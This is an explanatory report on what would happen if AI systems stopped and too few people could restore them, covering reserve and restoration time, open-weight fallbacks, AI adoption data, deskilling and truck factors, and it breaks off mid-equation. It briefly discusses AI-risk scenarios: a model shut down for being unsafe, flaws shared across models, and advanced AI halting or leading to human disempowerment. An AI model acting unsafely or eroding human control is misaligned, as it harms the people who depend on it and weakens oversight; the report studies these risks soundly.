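# If AI systems stopped and specialists could not restore them: the scenarios and how plausible they are

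## What the failure would be and how AI could stop

The failure would begin when artificial intelligence (AI) systems stopped running. The work that people had handed over to them would stop too, and too few people would still be able to do it by hand, or rebuild the technology, before serious harm set in. This could happen without a hostile machine or malicious user. No society has gone through it, and the idea has no settled name, although a novelist, an industrial psychologist and several AI-risk researchers have described parts of it since 1909.

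In this report, a *stop* is any event after which an AI system no longer serves its users, whether the cause is a server crash, a court order or anything else. A *critical function* is a service whose long absence would lead to deaths or a breakdown of basic order, such as power, water, hospitals or payments. A *fallback* is a way of carrying out a function without the system that normally does it, such as an older program, a clerk with paper forms or a crew who can turn the valves by hand.

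### Four conditions and three outcomes

The failure needs four things to be true at the same time:

1. The stop is wide and long. If one provider's system goes down for an afternoon, its customers wait or go to a competitor.
2. A critical function has no adequate fallback.
3. Too few people can do the work themselves or repair the system.
4. Restoration time exceeds reserve time.

*Reserve time* (B) is how long a function can stay interrupted before serious harm begins, given its stocks and fallbacks, such as water in the towers, diesel for the hospital generator and cash in people's wallets. *Restoration time* (R) is how long it takes to bring back the system or an adequate substitute. Both are counted from when the system stops. Serious harm begins if R > B and lasts for roughly R − B.

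That comparison also accounts for the other conditions. A good fallback lengthens reserve time, and makes it unlimited if the fallback can perform the function indefinitely. A shortage of skilled people lengthens restoration time. It is still useful to treat the conditions separately, because each involves different evidence and different remedies.

The same comparison separates the possible outcomes. In a short interruption, the function comes back before the reserves run out. In a long but repairable loss, the reserves run out first, and people suffer and some may die before the function returns. A *permanent loss* is one that the surviving people, records and tools cannot reverse with any realistic effort. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) draws a similar line between a severe but recoverable disaster and a permanent one, and adds that recovery need not reproduce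 today's institutions or technologies. By that standard, a town that goes back to hand-operated pumps for good has recovered its water supply, even if it never gets its AI back. Permanent loss of AI is therefore different from permanent loss of a critical function, which is much worse.

Evidence for one condition of the failure is easily mistaken for evidence of the whole. A survey finding that most young programmers cannot work without an AI assistant would be evidence about the supply of skilled people, but not about whether a hospital can run on paper for a month or how soon the assistant would come back. A log of outages shows that AI services stop, but if every outage in it ended within a day, it is also evidence against lasting stops. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that in AI catastrophes generally, the initiating failure, its spread, the failure of a safeguard and the loss of realistic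 recovery options each need a separate explanation.

The chance that all four conditions hold together depends heavily on how they are linked. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 30 per cent chance of holding at some time in a given decade. If they were independent, the chance of all four holding together would be 0.3⁴, or about 0.8 per cent. They probably aren't independent. A company that trusts its AI enough to let its paper procedures lapse has likely stopped training staff in the manual work too, so the missing fallback and the missing people tend to occur together. In the extreme case, where one set of circumstances brings about all four conditions, the joint chance is 30 per cent, almost forty times as high as if they were independent.

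### An invented utility

In a hypothetical water utility, the AI system that runs the pumps and treatment works stops. Running the works by hand takes 20 skilled operators, and the utility has kept 4. Each of them can train 4 more people in a month, so on day 30 the utility has 16 new operators plus the original 4, and its restoration time is 30 days.

Whether this counts as a disaster depends on how long the town's reserves last, which has nothing to do with skill. With 10 days of reserves, the town has no safe water from day 10 to day 30. With 60 days of reserves, the operators take over with 30 days' supply left, and most residents may never learn how few operators there were. Counting the operators before the stop would have revealed the same alarming shortage in both towns.

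The starting number matters in a less obvious way. If a utility starts with S operators, each operator trains t others a month, and new operators can teach from the following month, the utility has S × (1 + t)ⁿ operators after n months. Here t is 4, so the number of operators grows fivefold each month.

| Operators at the start | Who teaches in the first month | Operators on day 30 | Day on which staffing reaches 20 |
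|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | all 4 | 20 | 30 |
| 4 | 2, while the other 2 keep part of the works running | 12 | 60 |
| 1 | the only one | 5 | 60 |
| 0 | nobody | 0 | never |

In the row where operators have to work and teach at once, the date slips by a month, and a utility with 60 days of reserves has no margin left. This case is more realistic, because the people who can train others are also the people everyone wants at the controls. Going from four operators to one delays the town by 30 days, but with no operators, as in the last row, the delay may never end. Before training could begin, the town would need manuals good enough to learn from or operators lent by a neighbouring utility. The loss would be permanent only if the town had neither and could not work out the methods afresh.

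The example is optimistic in some respects. It assumes willing trainees and a trade that people can learn in a month. It also treats the utility as independent of other services, although the time needed to restore one function can depend on restoring another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues), a survey of the evidence with contributions from over 100 experts, gives the example of New York after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. The airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because road and rail disruption kept airline employees from getting to work.

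Bengio and colleagues sort the measures that prepare a society for such shocks into four functions: resisting a shock, absorbing it, recovering from it and adapting afterwards. Absorption corresponds roughly to reserve time and recovery to restoration time. One of their examples of absorption is a design that keeps humans involved so that critical functions continue when AI systems fail, which works only if those humans can still do the job. They found little concrete evidence on how well most such measures work against AI-related harms. This is a serious gap because a utility or a hospital can change its reserve time in advance more easily than its restoration time.

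### Where the idea comes from

E. M. Forster described most of the pattern in his 1909 short story "The Machine Stops". People live in separate underground cells, and a worldwide Machine supplies their air, food, light, music and conversation. Its makers left full instructions, but each later specialist has mastered only part of them, and nobody understands the whole. When faults appear, people complain about the music and the smell of the bathwater, then learn that the Mending Apparatus, the part of the Machine that repairs the rest, itself needs mending. They get used to the defects. Then the Machine stops and the people underground die, although a few others remain alive on the surface.

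All four conditions hold in the story, and reserve time is close to zero. The Mending Apparatus is also an early example of a *circular dependency*, in which repairing a system requires that same system to be working. The story is not evidence about real societies, because Forster invented a world with one Machine, no stocks and no spare mechanics. Whether real societies drift towards that arrangement is an empirical question.

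Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, gave the first careful account of how people could lose the skills they need when automation fails. Her paper "Ironies of Automation" (1983) describes a designer who automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator with the rest, including watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. But people keep a manual skill by using it, so an operator who has spent years watching screens may in effect be a beginner when they take over. They also need more skill than usual at that point, because something has already gone wrong. When a person or an occupation loses a skill because a machine does the work, later writers call it *deskilling*.

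Bainbridge noticed a delay in this process that matters a great deal for AI. The supervisors of automated plants in her day had once run such plants by hand, but the next generation of operators would never have the chance to acquire the same skills. Good performance during the first years of automation is therefore weak evidence about later years. She also argued that the most reliable systems may need the largest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. However, she was writing about single plants and cockpits. When a plant's operators fail, engineers from elsewhere can usually help, and she did not offer the arguments needed to extend her conclusions to a whole society.

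Writers on AI risk began discussing the stop itself in the 2010s, at first in rather philosophical terms. Turchin's *A Map: AGI Failures Modes and Levels* (2015) lists ways in which a very advanced AI could go wrong, including by halting. It might halt because it has finished every task it has, or because it concludes that its goals are arbitrary and that the best way to pursue a meaningless goal is to stop. The post hardly discusses the people who depend on such an AI. A reader pointed out in a comment that even a friendly AI's halt could be an existential risk if that AI controlled all the robots.

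In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) imagined a single AI that has improved itself until it runs the world. They observed that if it halts, everything it controls halts too, possibly including critical infrastructure. They suggested that it could halt because a stray atomic decay flips one bit in the file describing its goals, because an update to its code introduces a bug, or because it loses control of its surroundings while restarting. They expected a superhuman AI to give itself something like a safe mode. They also thought that a less centralised design, more like the Internet, might withstand bugs better, though its parts might come into conflict.

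Turchin and Denkenberger's halting scenario has limited relevance to present systems because it concerns one AI with worldwide control, which they placed around 2100, whereas many companies run today's AI services and customers can move between them. They also called late-stage halting "a low-probability event". Their discussion of computer viruses in the same paper fits the present better. They wrote that power generation, transport and food production could once continue without computers but are coming to depend on them completely, so turning off the computers would in time leave people without food, heating and medication. They added that nuclear plants, spent-fuel stores and dams become dangerous without intensive maintenance. For such sites, reserve time measures how long they can go unattended before they start to cause harm. This argument does not require a superintelligence, but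 it does require evidence that the old manual methods have gone, which the paper asserts as a trend and does not measure.

Other work discusses *enfeeblement*, in which dependence on machines is itself the harm, even if the machines never fail. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell worried that people who can leave the running of civilisation to machines will lose the incentive to learn how it works, and he cited Forster's story. "X-Risk Analysis for AI Research" (2022), by Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, lists enfeeblement among the hazards of advanced AI and uses the word to mean that humanity delegates more and more important tasks until it can no longer govern itself.

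The failure considered here requires AI systems to stop, people to be unable to repair them, and reserves to be too small to bridge the gap. Work on halting describes how systems could stop but includes little about who could repair them. The inability to repair them appears in work on enfeeblement, whose scenarios do not depend on a stop. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that delegation alone does not amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

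### What a trained model needs in order to run

How hard it is to recover from a stop depends mostly on what survives it. The most valuable part of an AI system is also the easiest to preserve. A trained model consists mainly of its *weights*, the numbers set during training that turn an input into an output. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, but the weights are stored as files that anyone with access can copy to another disk. If a copy exists elsewhere, the model survives a fire that destroys the building where it runs.

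Running an AI model takes not only its weights but also suitable chips, electricity, software that loads the model and answers requests, and someone who knows how to set all this up. It may also take permission from the model's owner.

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private, and customers use those models over the Internet. If the company stops serving a model, its customers have no copy to restart. Other developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download such an *open-weight* model and run it on their own computers. Websites that host the files can delete them, but copies that people have already stored keep working, and Bengio and colleagues stress that nobody can recall them. Their report treats this mainly as a danger, because a model with harmful abilities stays in circulation, but stored copies would also give people some protection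 if AI services stopped.

Open-weight models are the insurance, and by the latest measurement the best one was about three months behind the closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model on 3 December 2026, matched a score on an index of capabilities that a publicly available closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the index, and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

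Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 2026) reports a gap of six to seven months in computer security, which matters because a society under cyberattack would want security skills from its fallback. The lag may also grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimates a lag of up to nine months for Chinese developers, who make many of the leading open-weight models. It attributes this to tighter American controls on chips and new defences against distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another.

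Even nine months is short compared with the time an organisation takes to reorganise its work around AI. A firm that lost every closed model in December 2026 and moved to Kimi K3.1 Pro would, on Raschka's measure, be back at the level of the closed models of early September. If its work ran well then, it could probably run again. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judged in August that open models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could already do many of the coding and multi-step tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue. But even if the new model scored as well as the old one, staff would have to reconnect their software to it and check that it behaves acceptably in their own setting, and the people who can do this may be scarce.

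Hardware limits the fallback too. The largest open-weight models contain around a trillion weights, which at one byte each fill a terabyte of memory, far more than an ordinary office computer has. Smaller models fit. *Open-weight models*, a collection of Epoch AI's findings, includes an August 2025 estimate that models able to run on consumer graphics chips trail the best AI by a year or less. A hospital that had stored and tested such a model before the stop would have a modest fallback that works without any outside provider. If it waited until the stop to download one, it would depend on the network and the hosting sites.

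### Kinds of stop, by what survives

A service outage leaves the weights, chips, staff and contracts intact. The provider's engineers have to find the fault and restart the service, as they did after the outage of September 2026. This restart is simple as long as the engineers can diagnose the fault without the AI that has gone down, and someone on the staff understands the software well enough to know where to look. If the engineers do all their debugging through their own model, they need the model in order to restore it. An open-weight model on a separate machine, or a competitor's service, is a cheap way to avoid this circular dependency.

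A legal or commercial withdrawal removes permission or money but leaves the equipment intact. A government bans a service, a provider cuts off a customer or a country, or a company goes bankrupt. Restarting is technically as easy as after an outage, and a new law or owner can make it happen in a day. Customers who can lawfully use another provider may not need to wait. Restarting gets harder over time, however, because staff find other jobs, and a buyer who acquires the weights two years later gets the files without the people who knew how to serve them. Some withdrawals remove only one thing a developer needs, such as computing capacity. Tom's Hardware describes a case in which the United States tightened its rules on renting chip capacity in Asian data centres to Chinese entities, and the developer of the GLM models reportedly had to postpone releases. Such a rule does not switch off open-weight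 models that people have already downloaded.

Suppose instead that an operator switches a model off because it has turned out to be unsafe. The system is physically intact and could be restarted in minutes, but that would bring back the danger. Restoration therefore takes as long as the operator needs to find and remove the defect, or to replace the model. If only one version has the defect, the operator can return to the previous version and the stop is short. Recovery is harder if many models share the flaw, perhaps because their developers used similar training methods or the same data. Competitors' models and open-weight models then fall under the same suspicion, so the operator loses its fallbacks along with the original system. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that when essential institutions depend on shared models, their failures may become correlated. Operators might then have to choose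 between running a critical function without AI and running it with an AI they have good reason to distrust.

If data centres were destroyed, in a war for instance, people would still trust AI systems and be allowed to run them, but there would be too few chips. The weights would survive if somebody had kept copies at a distance. Open-weight models have an advantage here because their copies are scattered over many disks. Closed weights are a target for thieves, and Bengio and colleagues describe efforts by some developers to secure them against criminals and insiders. Extra copies make theft easier, so a company that guards its model well may have fewer copies that could survive a disaster. Governments could ration the surviving chips, putting hospitals and power grids ahead of advertising, and smaller models could take over part of the load on ordinary computers. Full restoration would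 have to wait for new buildings, power connections and chips. If the chip factories still worked, people could eventually repair the loss, but it would take a long time.

An end to chip production would not stop any AI systems at first, because models would keep running on existing chips. Capacity would then shrink as the chips wore out, at a rate that depends on how heavily people used them. To restore the supply, people would have to rebuild the factories, the machines inside them, and the trades that make those machines. Much of this work depends on *tacit knowledge*, which people learn by practicing alongside someone who has it and never fully write down. Former employees would hold much of that knowledge, and they would grow older in the meantime. Restoration time is therefore probably longer than for any other kind of stop. Reserve time is also longer, because the remaining chips can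 serve critical functions first and the AI models running on them can help with the rebuilding. A permanent loss of AI is easiest to imagine in this scenario, but it would require people to fail to restart production during all the years in which the old chips still run. For the loss of water or power to be permanent, people would also have to fail, over the same years, to relearn how to run the pumps and the grid without AI.

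## Workforce and usage data on who depends on AI and who can work without it

Two of the conditions for the failure, a lack of fallbacks and a lack of people with the necessary skills, should show up in ordinary statistics before any stop happens. Business surveys record how many firms use AI, and payrolls and software archives give some indication of who could do the work without it. But hardly anyone collected these data to study a stop. Adoption figures are also easy to misread as measures of dependence, because a firm can use AI every day and lose only speed without it.

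### How many firms use AI

The Census Bureau, which surveys employers every two weeks, has the broadest figures for the United States. In its survey covering 19 October to 1 November 2026, 25.0 per cent of businesses said they had used AI in the previous two weeks, up from 17.3 per cent about a year earlier, according to the series in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Use varies widely by industry. In the spring, when the national rate was 19.8 per cent, the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported rates of 39.7 per cent in the information sector, 33.9 per cent in finance and insurance, and around 14 per cent in retail.

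The share of firms using AI understates how many people work with it, because large employers use it more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18 per cent of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32 per cent when firms were weighted by number of employees. Some employees also use AI at firms that have not formally adopted it. In a separate survey of workers, reported in the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), 41 per cent had used generative AI for work by November 2025.

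Estimates of AI use also depend on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about any business function. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) shows that about 12 per cent of firms with 250 or more employees answered yes to the old question in September 2025, and about 30 per cent to the new one by February 2026. Some of the increase may be real growth, but much of it probably comes from firms that use AI in the office and not in what they sell. The old question was arguably the better measure of dependence, because a bakery that writes its adverts with AI can still bake when the AI stops.

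Surveys of small businesses give much higher numbers. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, found that 66 per cent of them use AI. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports 86 per cent among former participants in a Goldman Sachs training programme, who are not typical of small businesses. More tellingly, the Goldman Sachs survey found that only 15 per cent had fully integrated AI into their core operations. In the Chamber's survey, which Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026) summarises, 78 per cent of AI users said that limiting their access would slow their growth, which would hurt them but is much less serious than having to stop operating.

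### Where work would slow and where it would stop

Johnny Yu, an analyst at the market research firm IDC, says in ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* that AI is still usually an accelerator and seldom a core part of how an application functions, so after a disaster a company should first restore its critical services in the ordinary way. The Census working paper's findings are consistent with this view. Two thirds of the firms using AI used it only to assist with tasks, and 57 per cent used it in three or fewer business functions, most often in sales and marketing. Only 2 per cent of firms reported cutting jobs because of AI.

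But a firm can come to depend on a tool that only speeds up its work, without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose an insurer grows without hiring or dismissing anyone, until its ten clerks with AI process as many claims as fifteen could without it. If the AI stops, the clerks still know how to process a claim, but they finish only two thirds of each day's work and the rest adds to a backlog. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* suggests that this is common. Six in ten small firms using AI said they produced more without adding staff, and firms were about four times as likely to skip a hire as to lay someone off. Layoff figures miss almost all of this kind of dependence because they don't count skipped hires.

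Evidence on the critical functions is patchy, though banks are the best documented. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed British financial firms in 2024 and found that 75 per cent used AI, but only 2 per cent of the uses involved fully autonomous decisions. The firms rated 62 per cent of their uses as having low importance to the business and 16 per cent as having high importance. If AI stopped, regulators would want to know about the high-importance uses, which have probably grown in number since the survey. Nearly half the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, often because someone else had built it.

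In the same autumn survey, 25.3 per cent of American health care and social assistance businesses reported using AI, according to Kent Applied's figures, though this sector includes child care as well as hospitals. Use is far higher among hospitals, 71 per cent of which had predictive AI connected to their electronic records in 2024, according to the US health department's technology office. These models typically flag patients at risk of deteriorating, or help with billing and appointments. A ward that lost them would go back to nurses' observations and its older scoring charts. Losing the electronic records, which are conventional software, would disrupt the ward much more.

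Power and water utilities publish less data. Grid operators use machine learning to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms, and water companies use it to find leaks and predict pump failures. If these forecasts stopped, control rooms could use older methods or operators' judgement, though they would burn more fuel or leak more water. Conventional control systems would still open valves and balance the load. In December 2025, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and foreign partners advised operators who add AI to industrial control systems to keep human oversight and plan for the AI failing. No regulator appears to publish a count of plants that could not run without AI, though such a count would be more useful here than any adoption survey.

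Yu's rule does not hold for services where a model hosted by another company does the work itself, such as a claims desk staffed by software agents. Yu points out that companies planning to rely heavily on such services have few ways to guarantee that they stay up. ITPro recommends preparing and testing another model, a reduced service or a manual process in advance. Only the manual process, which needs people to run it, would still work if every provider stopped.

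### Code that AI wrote

Software is the field where AI does the largest documented share of the work. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), says in *Cloud Next '26* that AI generates 75 per cent of the company's new code, up from 50 per cent the previous autumn, and that engineers approve it. According to *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic could attribute to its model, Claude, more than 80 per cent of the lines that entered its main codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

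Both companies sell AI coding tools, and nobody outside them has audited either number. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* doubted an earlier claim by Anthropic's chief executive that the share had reached 90 per cent. Anthropic now explains that its leaders' estimates of 90 per cent or more include scripts and experimental code, which its published figure leaves out. The share of lines written by AI is also weak evidence of who made the difficult decisions. Even if the true shares were much lower, these engineers would still have changed how they work within about two years.

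Code keeps running after the AI that wrote it stops, but maintenance would slow down, such as fixing faults, closing security holes and adapting the code to new equipment. The damage would therefore be gradual, and the reserve time of AI-written software is roughly the time until it breaks in a way its owners cannot fix.

The volume of code makes working without AI harder. A typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. At that rate, one quarter adds as much code as two years did before, so an engineer who went back to the 2024 pace would have a great deal of code to maintain and little time to read it. Anthropic cautions that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It also quotes an employee who had written no code for about five months, and another who said that on days when everything breaks,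 "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". This evidence all comes from one company, which is an extreme user of AI. There seem to be no comparable figures for the firms that write software for hospitals or power grids.

### Counting the people who maintain old systems

Some critical functions depended on a small and ageing group of programmers well before AI coding tools existed. COBOL is a programming language from 1959, and many banks, insurers and governments still run COBOL programs on mainframes, the large computers that process their transactions. These systems don't need AI to run, but they show what a shortage of specialists looks like, and companies now offer AI as the solution to that shortage.

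The shortage of COBOL programmers is hard to measure. Official US employment statistics do not count them separately from other programmers. The best available age data come from a 2012 Computerworld survey of IT professionals, in which half said that the average age of their COBOL staff was 45 or more, and 22 per cent said 55 or more. A 2018 Forrester Consulting study found that companies had lost 23 per cent of their mainframe staff over five years and left 63 per cent of those posts unfilled. Compuware, which sold mainframe software, paid for the study, and some of the companies may have left posts unfilled because they needed fewer people.

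Better-known figures are even less well supported. Articles often say that the average COBOL programmer is about 60, or that a tenth of them retire each year, without naming a survey that readers could check. The claims that 220 billion lines of COBOL are in use and that COBOL handles 95 per cent of cash machine transactions usually trace back to a 2017 Reuters graphic, which does not show how the figures were calculated. Micro Focus, which sells COBOL tools, put the total at around 800 billion lines in 2022. The two estimates of lines in use differ by a factor of almost four, so neither is a good basis for working out how many specialists the world needs.

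This shortage is easy to misread. In 2020 the governor of New Jersey appealed for COBOL volunteers when unemployment claims overwhelmed the state's systems. The historian Mar Hicks later argued in "Built to Last" (2020) that the COBOL programs had coped and that the trouble lay in the newer website in front of them, written in Java. In any case, a competent programmer can learn COBOL fairly quickly, but it takes much longer to learn why a particular bank's program, after forty years of amendments, treats certain accounts differently, and even an expert COBOL volunteer from another state would not know that.

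### How a truck factor is computed

The *truck factor* is an attempt to measure that local knowledge. It is the smallest number of people whose departure would leave a software project without enough knowledge to continue, and the name comes from imagining that a truck hits them. Guilherme Avelino and colleagues, in "A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors" (2016), estimated it from records of which programmers had changed which files.

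Their method gives each developer a score for each file:

score = 3.293 + 1.098 × F + 0.164 × D − 0.321 × ln(1 + A)

F is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise, D is the number of changes the developer made to it, and A is the number of changes others made. Suppose Ana created a file and changed it 10 times, while Ben changed it 5 times. Ana scores 3.293 + 1.098 + 1.640 − 0.575, or about 5.46, and Ben scores about 3.34. A developer counts as an author of the file if their score is at least 3.293 and more than 75 per cent of the highest score for that file. Ben's score is only 61 per cent of Ana's, so Ana is the sole author.

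The method then removes the developer who has authored the most files, then the next, and so on until more than half of all files have no author left. The number of developers removed is the truck factor. If Ana is the only author of 60 files out of 100, the project's truck factor is 1.

Avelino and colleagues estimated the truck factor of 133 popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found that it was one or two in 65 per cent of them. Many of these projects are components that companies build into their own products. A low truck factor suggests that a project depends on very few people, but it doesn't show what happens when they leave.

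In a later study, "On the Abandonment and Survival of Open Source Projects" (2019), Avelino and other colleagues followed 1,932 popular open source projects and found that 315 of them, or 16 per cent, had lost all their main developers. New developers took over 128 of these, so 41 per cent survived. The newcomers stepped in mainly because they used the software themselves. Their main obstacles included a lack of time and difficulty getting permission to change the official copy.

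The 41 per cent figure can't be used as the chance that a bank would recover after losing its last mainframe expert. A bank's chance could be higher, because it would pay for help and a government might force former employees' new employers to lend them. Users of an abandoned free project can often switch to another, so many projects probably died because nobody needed them badly enough. But a bank's chance could also be lower, because outsiders have never seen its code, whereas anyone can read open-source code and join in. The study is fairly convincing evidence that strangers can take over a program after everyone who knew it best has gone. It does not establish how quickly they can do so, which determines whether restoration time exceeds reserve time.

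### Young workers in exposed jobs

Today's young workers will have to become the next experts. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, economists at Stanford University, use payroll records to track young people in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks, such as software development and customer service. In their August 2026 update, they report no widespread displacement of workers, but find that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs is 19 per cent below that of their peers. The gap was 13 per cent in their first paper, a year earlier.

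ChatGPT arrived in late 2022, around the same time as other changes that would each hit junior programmers hard. Interest rates had risen sharply, technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic, and a change in US tax law had made software development more expensive. In the first paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to separate out these effects by comparing exposed and less exposed workers inside the same firm and by excluding technology firms, and the gap remained. This weakens the rival explanations but doesn't rule them out, because a firm short of money may cut its junior office staff first whether or not it has AI.

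International evidence also gives some reason to doubt that AI alone caused the American gap. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of the studies available by September 2025, compares a 13 per cent fall in junior hiring at US firms adopting AI with Danish results showing effects smaller than 1 per cent. Denmark should probably have shown a larger effect if AI were the only cause, though its different labour laws and slower staff turnover may explain part of the contrast. AI looks like a plausible contributor to the American gap, but its share is uncertain.

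When fewer people enter an occupation, whatever the cause, the shortage of experts appears years later. Take an occupation of 40,000 people, which 1,000 enter each year and where everyone stays for 40 years. If entry falls by 19 per cent for ten years, the occupation has 1,900 fewer people, a loss of under 5 per cent that is easy to overlook. But the whole loss is among those with less than ten years' experience. Ten years later, the gap has moved to those with ten to twenty years' experience, who would normally handle the difficult faults and train beginners. Doubling the number of beginners hired at that point would not add anyone with fifteen years' experience. Models of apprenticeship can show when such a gap closes by itself and when it makes itself worse.

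*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) suggests why employers might not notice in time that they are losing capability. Rohde argues that AI keeps output high, managers take that output as proof that they still have the capability behind it, and they hire fewer beginners. He calls this *capability masking*. The paper synthesizes other people's findings and does not measure how often this happens. It also starts from software, and the data on young workers are mostly about office jobs. We can learn little from those data about the technicians who repair transformers or run a treatment works, whose trades may be short of recruits for reasons unrelated to AI.

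### Comprehension debt

Even a fully staffed organisation can run software that its staff don't fully understand, a gap known as *comprehension debt*. The gap grows when programs change faster than people can read the changes, and it causes problems when something fails in an unfamiliar way.

In "Programming as Theory Building" (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the essential part of a program is its programmers' understanding of it, which no documentation fully captures. He described a team that took over another group's compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run. The new team had the full text, documentation and advice from the original group, yet it kept proposing additions that would have ruined the design. The original group saw the problem immediately. Naur considered a program dead once the team that understood it broke up, even if the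 program kept running. When AI writes a program, there may never have been a human team that understood it.

The evidence that AI has made the debt larger is mostly testimony. After Microsoft's long outage in autumn 2026, the Hindustan Times interviewed technology executives, and several said that AI agents now change code faster than engineers can meaningfully review it. Govind Rammurthy, who runs the security company eScan, described systems that work until an unusual case arises and no single engineer knows enough to diagnose it quickly. Some of the executives sell services that address the problem. Microsoft has not attributed the outage to AI-written code, so it can't be counted as an example of the problem.

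Rohde relies on a 2025 trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Experienced developers working on large projects they knew well took 19 per cent longer with AI tools, but believed the tools had sped them up. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions. The tools used in the trial are now badly out of date, so its estimate of speed is weak evidence about current tools. The finding about self-perception may still hold. If skilled people misjudged something as simple as how long a task took, managers should be wary of relying only on staff's own accounts of whether they understand their code.

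A direct test would compare how long engineers without AI take to repair a fault in a system that AI largely wrote and a similar fault in a system people wrote. Without such tests, any estimate of the debt's size is a guess. Some evidence suggests the problem may be less serious. Many Anthropic staff think Claude's code is now about as easy to understand and build on as their own, and a retrospective check found that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot website. Clearer code with fewer faults would reduce the debt, or at least delay its effects. But Claude also does the automated review, so engineers would lose that too if AI systems stopped.

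### Can AI replace the missing specialists?

The most persuasive reply to these worries is that AI is unusually good at work for which specialists are scarce, such as reading a million lines of unfamiliar code. Morgan Stanley said in 2025 that its in-house tool, which turns old code into plain English descriptions, had processed nine million lines in about five months and saved developers 280,000 hours. Pichai describes a complex code migration at Google that agents and engineers finished six times faster than engineers alone could have a year earlier. At Anthropic, Claude made over 800 fixes to one class of errors in April 2026, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. These companies are reporting their own successes, and the last figure is one engineer's guess, but it is believable that AI speeds up this work.

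This may lower an organisation's dependence or only move it from a retired programmer to an AI, depending on what is left when the AI stops.

| How the organisation uses AI | What it has after a stop | Dependence |
|---|---|---|
| AI explains the old program in writing, and staff check and study the explanation | The old program, a guide to it and people who have read it | Lower |
| AI translates the program into a common language, and staff learn to maintain the result | A program that many more people can work on | Lower, once the staff can manage alone |
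| AI maintains the old program as the last specialists retire | The old program and nobody who knows it | Moved to AI |
| AI rewrites the program and goes on maintaining it | A new program that nobody has ever known well | Moved to AI, and possibly greater than before |

The third and fourth uses are cheaper in the short run, because nobody has to be paid to study code that already works. They also weaken the case for hiring trainees. An organisation may plan a full translation but let its specialists go before it is finished, and if AI stopped halfway through, it would be left with two half-understood systems. Depending on AI is still less risky in one respect than depending on a particular expert. Nobody else has a retired programmer's memory, but another provider's model or a stored open-weight model could take over reading the code if the organisation had it ready. Moving the dependence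 to AI therefore reduces the ordinary risk from retirement but leaves the organisation more exposed to a stop that affects many models together.

The usual way of calculating truck factors may hide this change. When an engineer submits code that an AI wrote, the record often names the engineer as the author, so a project can appear to have ten knowledgeable people when none of them has read most of the code closely. If the calculation counted the AI as a developer, and the AI were the only real author of more than half the files, the project's truck factor would be 1. That figure would be too pessimistic where engineers review the code carefully, since people learn from reading code as well as writing it. An organisation can test how well its staff know a system by switching off the AI for a few days, planting a fault in a test copy, and timing how long they take to find it.

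## Mathematical models of how skills disappear

Payroll data can show that an occupation is hiring fewer beginners, but not whether it will recover or keep losing skill. That depends on how well beginners learn, how fast people forget and how many good teachers remain. Several researchers have written equations for these processes, but nobody can yet use them to forecast what AI will do to a real occupation, because most of the numbers needed are missing. The equations can still help identify the conditions under which a shortage of skilled people would get worse by itself.

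### Copying the best practitioner

A society can lose a useful technique even when everyone tries to learn it from the best practitioner. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich showed how in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), using a model of N people who practise a skill, such as making fishing nets. In each generation, all N learners try to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short because watching an expert doesn't reveal everything the expert knows. The most likely result is a skill level lower than the expert's by an amount α. Results vary around that level by an amount measured by β, so a few learners surpass the expert through luck or a successful experiment.

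Henrich describes the results with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with its longer tail on the high side. In this distribution the average lies γβ above the most likely value, where γ is a constant of about 0.577. The best of N people lies, on average, β ln N above the average of all N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The new generation's average is therefore α − γβ below the best member of the old generation, who was β ln N above the old average. Combining the two steps gives the central equation:

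change in average skill per generation = −α + β(γ + ln N)

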